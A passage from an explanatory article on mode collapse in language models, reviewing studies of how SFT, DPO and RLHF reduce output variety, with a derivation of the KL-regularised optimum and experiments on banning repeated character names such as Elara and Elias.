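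RLHF was an early suspected cause of the loss of variety. The title of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022, originally ended with "due to RLHF" because Janus believed that OpenAI had used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, the model it discussed. Janus then learned from several sources that this was wrong. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. Janus shortened the title and told readers to substitute "mystery method" for RLHF in the text.

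The unidentified method turned out to be a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which OpenAI had trained the model on answers that people rated highly. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in this model than in models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than their base models. These early experiments don't rule out human preferences as a cause, because supervised training on only top-rated answers also favours whatever raters like.

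Karouzos and colleagues cite a later paper, *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (2024), in which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues did find that RLHF reduces variety. RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both when the request was the same and when the requests differed. The second effect is more relevant to a name like Elias, which recurs in stories with different prompts.

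### Variety after each stage

Because Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, outsiders can measure how varied its answers are after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues did this for the 7B model, generating 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measuring the average distance between the answers' embeddings. They compared three versions: Think, which reasons in writing before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

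The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT, and the later stages barely changed the total. The Instruct model ended up about as narrow, but its losses were spread across stages, with 38% lost during SFT and another 23 percentage points during DPO.

Instruct's SFT, however, started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That model had only 38% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, so a round of SFT can restore variety. This is probably because the answers in Instruct's SFT data came from a wider range of sources, while two models wrote those for Think's. Karouzos and colleagues note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

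RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, but its training included no reward for good creative writing, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only half the time. Think and Instruct beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but 16 of their stories had only as much variety as about 2.6 completely different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. Think's stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, so a measure based on wording alone would have shown a gain in variety.

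Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on a coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. The same calculation isn't possible for stories, because they have no correct answer.

Parikh used requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", and sampled 20 answers to each from every training stage of three models. In the 32B version of Olmo, the share of answers that matched the most common answer from 105 chat models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT. It then changed little, to 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the rise after SFT came from the model learning to answer the request at all.

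*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that preference tuning is the main cause. It compares ten answers to each of 200 questions at three stages of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. A program grouped answers that shared enough words. All ten answers fell into one group for no questions in the base model, three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4.0%) after DPO, so the case that DPO is the main cause rests on five additional questions. The average number of groups per question, which uses all the data, fell by almost the same amount after SFT as it did after DPO.

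Fortier and colleagues compared the training stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model family, using the requests and the similarity measure from *Artificial Hivemind*. They left base models out of this comparison because such models need different prompts to give usable answers.

| Study and model | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning, as a share of base | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
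| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning, as a share of base | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Parikh, Olmo 3.1 32B | Entropy of one-word answers, in bits | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Parikh, Tülu 3 8B | Entropy of one-word answers, in bits | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| Liu, Zephyr | Groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | – |
| Liu, Zephyr | Questions with a single group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |
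| Fortier and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | Similarity of answers | – | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Fortier and colleagues, Tülu 3.1 8B | Similarity of answers | – | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT already produces the convergence and that later stages add little. Olmo's results fit this conclusion better than Tülu's. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas have a median similarity of about 0.70, so Tülu's similarity of 0.706 after SFT could be almost entirely due to its answers addressing the same question. Most of Tülu's rise above that level came during DPO.

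Later stages seem to strengthen existing habits instead of replacing them. The requests that drew the most uniform answers after one stage were nearly the same after the next (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99). The paper also prints one metaphor about time from each of four models at each of three stages, and all twelve use a river.

The stage that appears to lose the most variety can depend on the measure. Suppose a favourite answer has a share of 10% in the base model, 50% after SFT and 90% after DPO. SFT and DPO each add 40 percentage points. But the chance that ten answers are all the favourite is only 0.1% after SFT and 35% after DPO, so a count like Liu's would show nearly all of the collapse at DPO. Entropy can show the larger loss at SFT. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over a thousand answers in the base model and over ten after each later stage, entropy falls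 by 6.8 bits at SFT and by only 1.9 at DPO.

The models also differ in their training data, and the word-based grouping used for Zephyr would fail to group two answers that express the same idea in different words. The evidence is best for Olmo, where the largest loss of variety from the base model occurs at SFT. But DPO removed much of the remaining variety in the Instruct model, so it would be a mistake to attribute the loss to a single stage for every model.

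### Favourites absent from the tuning data

Even if most of the variety is lost during SFT, the favourites may predate it. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used an image that might influence the answers on those topics. The researchers then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of the five topics.

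The model had a favourite image for most topics. When the researchers updated all of the model's weights, instead of training a small add-on as in their main experiments, a river appeared in 57% of the metaphors about time and a photograph in 79% of those about nostalgia. The most common image for doubt, a shadow, appeared in only 20%. When the researchers taught the model a second format, "Like Y, X is", it had similar favourites but used them less often. The river can't have come from the 30 example metaphors, so it most likely came from pretraining. However, Claude wrote those examples, so they may have taught the model to imitate a chat model's style as well as a format.

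Next, the researchers planted one metaphor about each topic in the training data, as the answer to exactly the request they would later use. They repeated the training with images of different popularity:

| Planted image | Its share of the metaphors afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | 48% to 92%, depending on the topic |
| The sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| A food, such as time as a sandwich | None took hold |

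Averaged over the five topics, the leading image's share rose from 39% to 69% when the planted metaphor used that image, and fell slightly, to 32%, when the planted metaphor used a food. The food metaphors had little effect on this share even though the model saw each one as the answer to the same request in all 14 passes through the training data.

Fortier and colleagues found that the model began to use even the sandwich as a metaphor for time once the training data contained five to seven copies. This weakens their conclusion that SFT can amplify a favourite but not introduce one, since seven copies are only about 0.7% of such a small training set. The images were also deliberately implausible, and a model would probably pick up a new character name more easily than a sandwich as a metaphor for time.

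### What base models already favour

The researchers also looked for favourites in base models directly. In the plainest prompt, the models had to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Their metaphors varied, with images for time ranging from a rubber band to a worm. A second prompt put three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, before the plain prompt. A third put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, so that the text resembled a chat model's answer. Both additions made the metaphors much more alike, and the chat-style opening had the stronger effect. The table shows the favourites under the third prompt and, for comparison, those of Llama after the format training.

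| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama after format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% | shadow |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% | map |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% | compass |

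A few polite words are thus enough to make a base model repeat itself, without any change to its weights. But Llama's most common output differed between the prompted base model and the fine-tuned one for three of the five topics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning merely reveals one underlying set of associations. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several such sets, and that the prompt or the tuning data determines which one appears.

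Their further tests support this. After three common opening metaphors, 82% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river and 17% used a thief. After three less conventional ones, the river's share fell to 27%, and 71% of the answers used one of 26 other images. Opening with metaphors about nature moved the answers towards seeds, mist and fog. The base model continues in the style it has been given, and conventional metaphors about time are mostly about rivers and thieves.

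"Sure! Happy to help." may also work so well because it is typical of chatbots. Their answers have become common on the web, so a base model trained on recent text may continue the phrase as a chatbot would. Some of the convergence in base models could then come from earlier chat models. This would less easily explain the effect of the well-known metaphors, which contain no such cue.

Parikh compared probabilities instead of sampled text, which avoided the problem of prompting a base model to answer. For each category, he took the most common answers from the 105 chat models, about six on average, and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. This was the chat models' most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32B Olmo, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the most common answer's share of the candidates'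 probability from 44% to 58%. This is consistent with SFT narrowing the output without changing which answer is most probable.

SFT may also make the favourite less dependent on the wording of the prompt. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found that, in random generation tests, a base model's output distribution varied with the phrasing of the prompt. After SFT, the distributions for different phrasings converged on one that the base model had already produced for some phrasing. The paper compares this to a crystal growing from a seed, with preference tuning only settling the structure. A favourite that stays the same when the prompt is reworded is one sign of a taste, and here it appeared because SFT made one of the base model's many patterns the usual one.

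### Changing the fine-tuning

Two experiments suggest that SFT does more than uncover what was already there, because changing how it works seems to make a real difference. In the first, Klypa and Cherednichenko kept the same training examples but changed the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

In standard SFT, an example raises the logit of its next token with a force proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The force disappears only when the token is certain. The altered loss multiplies it by

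$$g(p)=(1-p)^3-3p(1-p)^2\ln p$$

A token with a probability of 0.1 gets about 1.3 times the usual gradient, while one at 0.9 gets about 0.4% of it. Training therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model still gives a low probability. The altered loss also calculates probabilities at a temperature of 0.8 during training, which makes them more concentrated than the ones the model uses when it writes. As a result, training stops raising a token's probability sooner.

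Mistral-12B's answers to the same short request shared far more words and phrases after standard SFT. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 12.7 for the base model, 44.5 after standard SFT and 21.2 with the altered loss. A judge model's quality ratings were 3.8, 4.2 and 4.0 out of 5, respectively. For story endings, the altered loss brought the overlap almost back to the base model's level.

The paper illustrates this with answers to "Tell me a funny joke". The atoms joke and one about a chicken at a séance dominate the standard model's answers. Among the eleven entries for the altered loss, the atoms joke appears only once and the séance chicken twice. The others include a duck in a bar, an alligator in a vest and two different snowman jokes.

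Some of the newer jokes are nonsense, such as one that advises against putting clothes under trees because of the squirrels. Sampling at a higher temperature also tends to produce nonsense, and the two methods are related. If training ran to completion, calculating probabilities at a temperature of 0.8 during training would have the same effect as standard training followed by sampling at 1.25. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that real fine-tuning stops well before that point, so the results differ. But they sampled both models at temperature 1 in these tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain the standard model would have shown at a higher temperature.

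The second experiment separates the choice of what to write about from the writing. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, trained small models from scratch on documents in which short tags before each passage gave details such as its topic, location and the people in it. During SFT, the example answers also had tags, but the researchers excluded these from the loss. The models learned to write answers that fitted the tags without learning which tags the examples favoured. When they later received a request, they first generated tags and then wrote an answer to match.

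The experiment used stories beginning "Once upon a time" and averaged the entropy of eight features, including the main character's name and the location. For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the average was 8.56 in the ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard SFT and 8.30 with the tags. The tags thus recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in standard SFT. One story from the standard model is about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. One from the tagged model begins with the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein" and introduces a woman named Amira, though it soon becomes muddled.

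Without generating tags first, the same 2.5B model scored only 7.01, close to standard SFT. The model could still produce a broad range of subjects, but SFT had reduced the variety of the stories it wrote directly from a request. If the repeated names came from a bias in everything the model wrote, generating tags first should have helped much less.

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After standard SFT, the variety of topics in the output followed the variety in the training set. This is compatible with the failed sandwich, because 200,000 examples can reshape a model's habits even if one odd example among a thousand barely affects them. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models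 fitting the tuning data more closely.

### How a rare name can be a favourite

Elias appears only about four times per million words of web fiction, but a name that is rare overall can still be common in one kind of story. Its rarity therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that tuning mostly strengthens what a base model favours.

A name can be rare in fiction overall but common in one kind of story. Suppose a million stories of 1,000 words each contain 4,000 mentions of Elias, or four per million words, which matches the rate in web fiction. Suppose also that only 500 of the stories are gentle tales about a solitary craftsman or keeper, and that 200 of these have a hero called Elias, mentioned ten times in each. Those 200 tales contain half of all the mentions, and a model that has begun a tale of this kind should call its hero Elias 40% of the time. If post-training makes this the usual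 kind of story, the name becomes common too, even before any further loss of variety.

Parikh reports that the 32B Olmo base model, when asked to pick a word, never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT, it gave that answer in 27 of 198 attempts (14%), more often than any other word. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. The base model may already have slightly favoured it, since a word with a 1% chance of being picked would fail to appear in 199 attempts about one time in seven.

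A few SFT examples could also have had a large effect. Some of Olmo's SFT data show a model using a made-up tool that returns random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. The word's share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning, so post-training doesn't strengthen every favourite it produces.

The names and the lighthouse could also have come from either the base model or SFT. Olmo's post-training stories are a plausible source for the names but not for the lighthouse, so the lighthouse is more likely to be an association the base model already had. SFT could have introduced Elara, much as a few extra copies introduced the sandwich, while Elias could have come from either source. Researchers could test this directly by giving each public Olmo 3 checkpoint the same story openings and recording the probability of "Elias" as the hero's name. None of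 these studies included that test.

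## How preference training can turn a slight advantage into a near-certain answer

Suppose raters prefer one joke to any other 62% of the time. A model trained on their judgements may tell that joke in most conversations, not just somewhat more often than the rest. This can happen even if the training works exactly as intended, because of the quantity it maximises.

### What the training maximises

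RLHF raises the average reward of a model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model as it stood after SFT. For a single request, it maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over all possible answers, $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are its probabilities under the reference model and the model in training. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

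*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it is supposed to preserve variety and prevent mode collapse.

The best possible $\pi$ has an exact formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ must be zero:

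$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials then gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all answers. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues confirm that this is the only maximum by rewriting the whole objective as $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. They also built DPO from this formula, so it aims at the same optimum.

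The rewards come from comparisons between pairs of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which both methods normally use, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

### A hundred jokes

Suppose the reference model tells each of a hundred jokes 1% of the time. Raters prefer one of them to any other 62% of the time and are indifferent among the other 99. The favourite's reward is then 0.5 higher than the rest. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1}=e^5$, or about 148, relative to the others. The trained model therefore tells it 148/(148 + 99), or about 60%, of the time.

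| β | Growth in the favourite's weight | Its share after training | Chance that two jokes match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 12 times | 11% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 148 times | 60% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 times | 99.6% | 99% |

These are realistic values of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising posts. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, though, because doubling both leaves the result unchanged.

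Repeated training has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. If a developer trains at $\beta = 0.2$, makes the result the new reference model and trains again on the same preferences, each round multiplies the favourite's weight by $e^{2.5}$. Its probability after two rounds is 60%, the same as after one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

How often a model gives an answer therefore doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers it. The favourite would also reach 60% if raters preferred it 99.3% of the time and $\beta$ were 1, or if they preferred it only 51.2% of the time and $\beta$ were 0.01. Calculating the preference from the share requires $\beta$ and the reference model's probabilities, and outsiders have neither for most commercial models. In the example, the natural logarithm of 148 is 5, and multiplying by 0.1 recovers the reward gap of 0.5.

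The trained model's most common answer may not be the one raters prefer. Suppose the reference model produces joke B nine times as often as joke A, but raters prefer A 62% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model still produces B in 85% of the cases where it produces either joke. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it produces A in 94% of them.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this dependence on the reference model as a bias in the method. The paper shows that the trained model's odds match the raters' odds when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives all valid answers the same probability, which no real language model does. For pairs of answers drawn from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. The difference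 may come largely from length, since a longer answer's probability is a product of more token probabilities.

Removing the penalty would make the concentration worse. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer to another, a model that maximises reward alone will give only the first. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward, and the penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it. Xiao and colleagues instead propose rewarding the model for spreading its probability across answers, so that its probabilities match the raters' odds. The favourite among the hundred jokes would then appear 1.6% of the time.

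### Raters' liking for familiar text

In the example, raters happened to like one joke slightly more. Zhang and colleagues argue that such small advantages tend to go to the same kind of answer, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term is the answer's real quality. The second measures how typical the answer is by its probability under a base model, and $\alpha$ is the weight raters give to typicality.

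To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

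One of two equally correct answers can still be clumsy or rambling. A base model would probably give that answer a lower probability, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

Zhang and colleagues also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets against five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings to match on. In one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the judgements, so that result doesn't measure human taste.

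The effect on the trained model follows from substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If all the candidates are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and only the power remains. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution just as a temperature of $1/\gamma$ would. Typicality then decides between the candidates, and the answer that was already most probable gains the most. This should matter most for requests for jokes and stories, since so many answers are about equally good.

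The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Suppose one joke starts at 2% and 98 others at 1% each. If $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 6.7 and the leading joke rises to 51%. However, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses that of the whole answer. For a 30-token joke, $\alpha$ must therefore be divided by 30, which gives 0.019. That makes $\gamma$ about 1.2, and the leading joke rises only to 2.3%.

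For a name in a story, the same correction nearly eliminates the effect. If one name is ten times as probable as another, choosing it raises the average log-probability of an 850-token story by less than 0.003. With $\beta$ at 0.1, typicality bias of the measured strength would increase the name's tenfold lead by less than 2%. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the lead would grow almost fivefold. Typicality bias can therefore explain a model's favourite names only if the penalty is very weak, or if raters respond more strongly to a familiar name than to familiar wording in general.

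### When perfect training still aims at one answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a model would look like if its training reached the exact optimum. They compare two answers at a time, because $Z$ then cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

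If two answers start out equally probable, a small difference in reward can make one of them almost certain. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a $\beta$ of 0.001 as common. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer $e^{100}$ times as probable as the other, a number with 44 digits. More computing power or better data wouldn't restore the variety, because the optimal distribution itself has a single peak.

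If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Equal rewards are common in tasks where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1. A correct answer that was rare compared with another correct answer therefore remains so. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity too, because they want all high-reward answers to be highly probable. Compared with the reference model, however, the trained model has lost no variety among the correct answers.

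Their simplest experiment produced more collapse than this formula predicts. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 1, let alone those that settled on 2.

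One likely cause is that answers that come up more often also get reinforced more often, so a lead can grow even when the rewards are equal. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a similar argument and proposes an update rule that can reinforce an answer only by a finite amount.

To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to cancel their disadvantage. With this change, many runs produced the answers 1 and 2 about equally often.

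A test on open-ended requests gave a less dramatic result. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on requests from WildChat, with a reward model as the judge. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per test request. After two ordinary forms of reinforcement learning, it gave 3.96 and 3.88, changes well within the margin of error. With the altered reward, it gave 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of the penalty. Ordinary reward training can cause severe collapse, but it didn't here, possibly because the model had already lost much of its variety in earlier training or because this training stopped well short of the optimum.

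### What the theory leaves unexplained

The formula shows how training can enlarge a lead, but it takes the reference model's probabilities as given, so it can't explain why Elara had the lead. A preference for familiar text is a poor explanation for that name, because it hardly appears in published novels and many more familiar names would suit the same stories. Raters at different companies should also find much the same names familiar, yet the companies' models favour different ones.

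Parikh tested a simple version of the idea, that models give the word most common in ordinary text. The most popular answer from the 105 models was also the most common word among their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when asked for a vegetable, models said "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers. If models chose among the answers in each category in proportion to word frequency, the most popular answer's share would average 12%, not the actual 63%.

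That result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theory, which concerns how probable an answer is after a particular request. "Carrot" may well be the more likely word after "Name a vegetable". Parikh's base models ranked the chat models' favourite first far more often than chance, which fits the theory. But in that case, the favourite comes from pretraining rather than from the raters' judgements.

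Timing is a harder problem for this explanation, because much of the concentration in models such as Olmo appears during SFT, before any reward training. Later stages also don't always favour the most common output. DPO halved the share of "serendipity", the word the 32B Olmo chose most often after SFT. If preference tuning only sharpened the distribution it started from, that share should have grown.

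SFT does not always narrow a model's output, as Olmo 3 Instruct showed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be less or more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors.

Preferences can influence the examples used for SFT, so they can contribute to concentration that appears during SFT. Developers sometimes fine-tune on only the answers with high rewards, which GX-Chen and colleagues interpret as approximating the same optimum. Chat models also wrote many of Olmo's SFT examples, and preference tuning may already have narrowed those models' output. This could explain some of the early concentration, but nobody has measured how much.

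### Whose preference the reward encodes

A reward model combines many people's judgements into one number per answer, though those people often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% between annotators and 23% between annotators and researchers, even though the annotators were trained.

A win rate of 62% could mean that every rater slightly prefers the same joke, or that 62% of raters love it and the other 38% hate it. The reward gap is 0.5 either way because, as *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. If the model had only two jokes to choose from, both equally likely before training, and $\beta$ were 0.1, it would tell the majority's joke 99.3% of the time after training. The minority's joke would almost disappear, an outcome Xiao and colleagues call preference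 collapse.

Collecting more judgements would make the estimated reward more accurate, but it wouldn't remove a bias that most raters share. When a model supplies the judgements instead of people, as GPT-4 does in UltraFeedback, the reward encodes that model's preferences, which may come from earlier training. In the case of OpenAI's goblins, the company wanted the reward to encourage a playful personality and didn't intend it to encourage goblins.

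A name can also become more common without any rater preferring it, because raters judge whole stories. Suppose the gentle tales from the earlier example make up 1% of a reference model's stories, and the hero is called Elias in 40% of them but in only 0.1% of the other stories. Raters don't care about the names but slightly prefer the gentle tales, which get a reward 0.5 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises the share of gentle tales to 60% and the share of stories with a hero called Elias from 0.5% to 24%.

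Mozo Quesada and colleagues call typicality bias a root cause of mode collapse and describe Elara as a model's preferred name as well as its most frequent one. But Elara could be the most frequent name because raters liked it, because they liked the stories it appeared in, or because the reference model already used it more than any other.

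## What models write when the usual choice is blocked or many more samples are drawn

If training has only made one name much more likely than the others, the others should reappear when a user blocks that name or draws enough samples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried seven ways to make the names in stories less repetitive. They used the same pictogram prompts and 20 model versions as in their baseline count, and each version wrote about 200 stories per method.

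### Banning the favourite names

Instructing models to avoid clichéd names was the mildest method, and it had no measurable benefit. The average collision probability rose by 1.1 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. This may be because a model has no record of its other stories, and nothing in a single story shows that Elara is overused.

The researchers got better results by giving each version a list of its own 20 most common names and telling it not to use them. The average collision probability fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, or from the equivalent of an even choice among 14 names to one among about 61. (Both averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom names its characters.) The contribution of names that were common before the ban fell from 7.0 percentage points to 0.2, while that of new names rose from 0.2 to 1.4.

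Models banned from using their usual character names can settle on new ones, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the balloon effect. Gemma 3 27B had named 68 characters Tiber, and after the ban it named 44 Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam. Ministral 3 14B went from 30 characters called Elias to 42 called Veyra. Llama 3.3 70B began naming its characters when it received the list of banned names, and it called 78 Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. On average, the most common name's share of characters fell from 20.9% to 7.9%, so the paper's claim that the new names are just as concentrated as the old ones holds for some of these examples but not overall.

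The ban also made the names less realistic. In the English stories, the share of characters whose name appears in the US baby-name lists fell from 52.2% to 20.2%. In German, the share of registered names fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. Some of the added variety therefore consists of names like Zorvath, which could replace Elara in few stories.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a simpler ban test with GPT-4o, making 200 requests for each kind of random choice:

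| Request | Favourite | Favourite after a ban on the first |
|---|---|---|
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 42, 78% | 37, 52% |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 7, 97% | 3, 71% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G, 47% | K, 16% |

GPT-4o obeyed every ban. With numbers, another favourite took over, while with letters the ban removed most of the concentration.

These results suggest that the concentration is general, not tied to one name. Something in the training data may explain why a particular model uses Elara most often, but it can't explain why Zog becomes common once Elara is forbidden. This pattern fits a narrowed distribution, but it also fits a taste, since a person whose favorite is unavailable may pick the same second choice every time.

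A list of banned names probably works as a request for unusual ones. Qwen 3.6 35B replaced Elara with Zog and Zephyr, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Elias with Zorion and Thalric. If the models tended towards a particular style of name, the replacements should have resembled the originals more closely. Zephyr, a stock unusual name, or a close variant was among the three most common names in 8 of the 20 versions, from five companies, although each version had its own list of banned names. If so, the replacements show which names a model uses most when asked for unusual ones, rather than its next most likely names for the original request.

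Showing the pictograms as an image is a fairer test because it leaves the request almost unchanged. As the baseline counts showed, it reduced repetition in four of five models. It also changed the most common name in the same number of models: all three Qwen versions switched from Elara to Leo, and Ministral switched from Elias to Léo. Only Gemma kept the same name, Tiber. A stable preference for Elara shouldn't depend on whether the model is shown a drawing of an object or the word for it. But Leo was already second or third for the Qwen versions, so their ranking of names didn't have to change much.

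### Choosing among several sets of names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also developed a method that needs no list of forbidden names in the prompt. The model first writes a story with numbered placeholders for the characters. In a second request, it proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability. A program then scores every proposed name $n$ by its past use:

$$s(n)=\max\big(B(n),R(n)\big)$$

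$B(n)$ is the name's share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories. $R(n)$ is its share in the current run, which the program counts as zero until the run has more than 50 names. Adding up the scores of the names in set $i$ gives $s_i$, and the program picks that set with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\,e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the model stated and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as the optimum of reward training, with past use as a negative reward.

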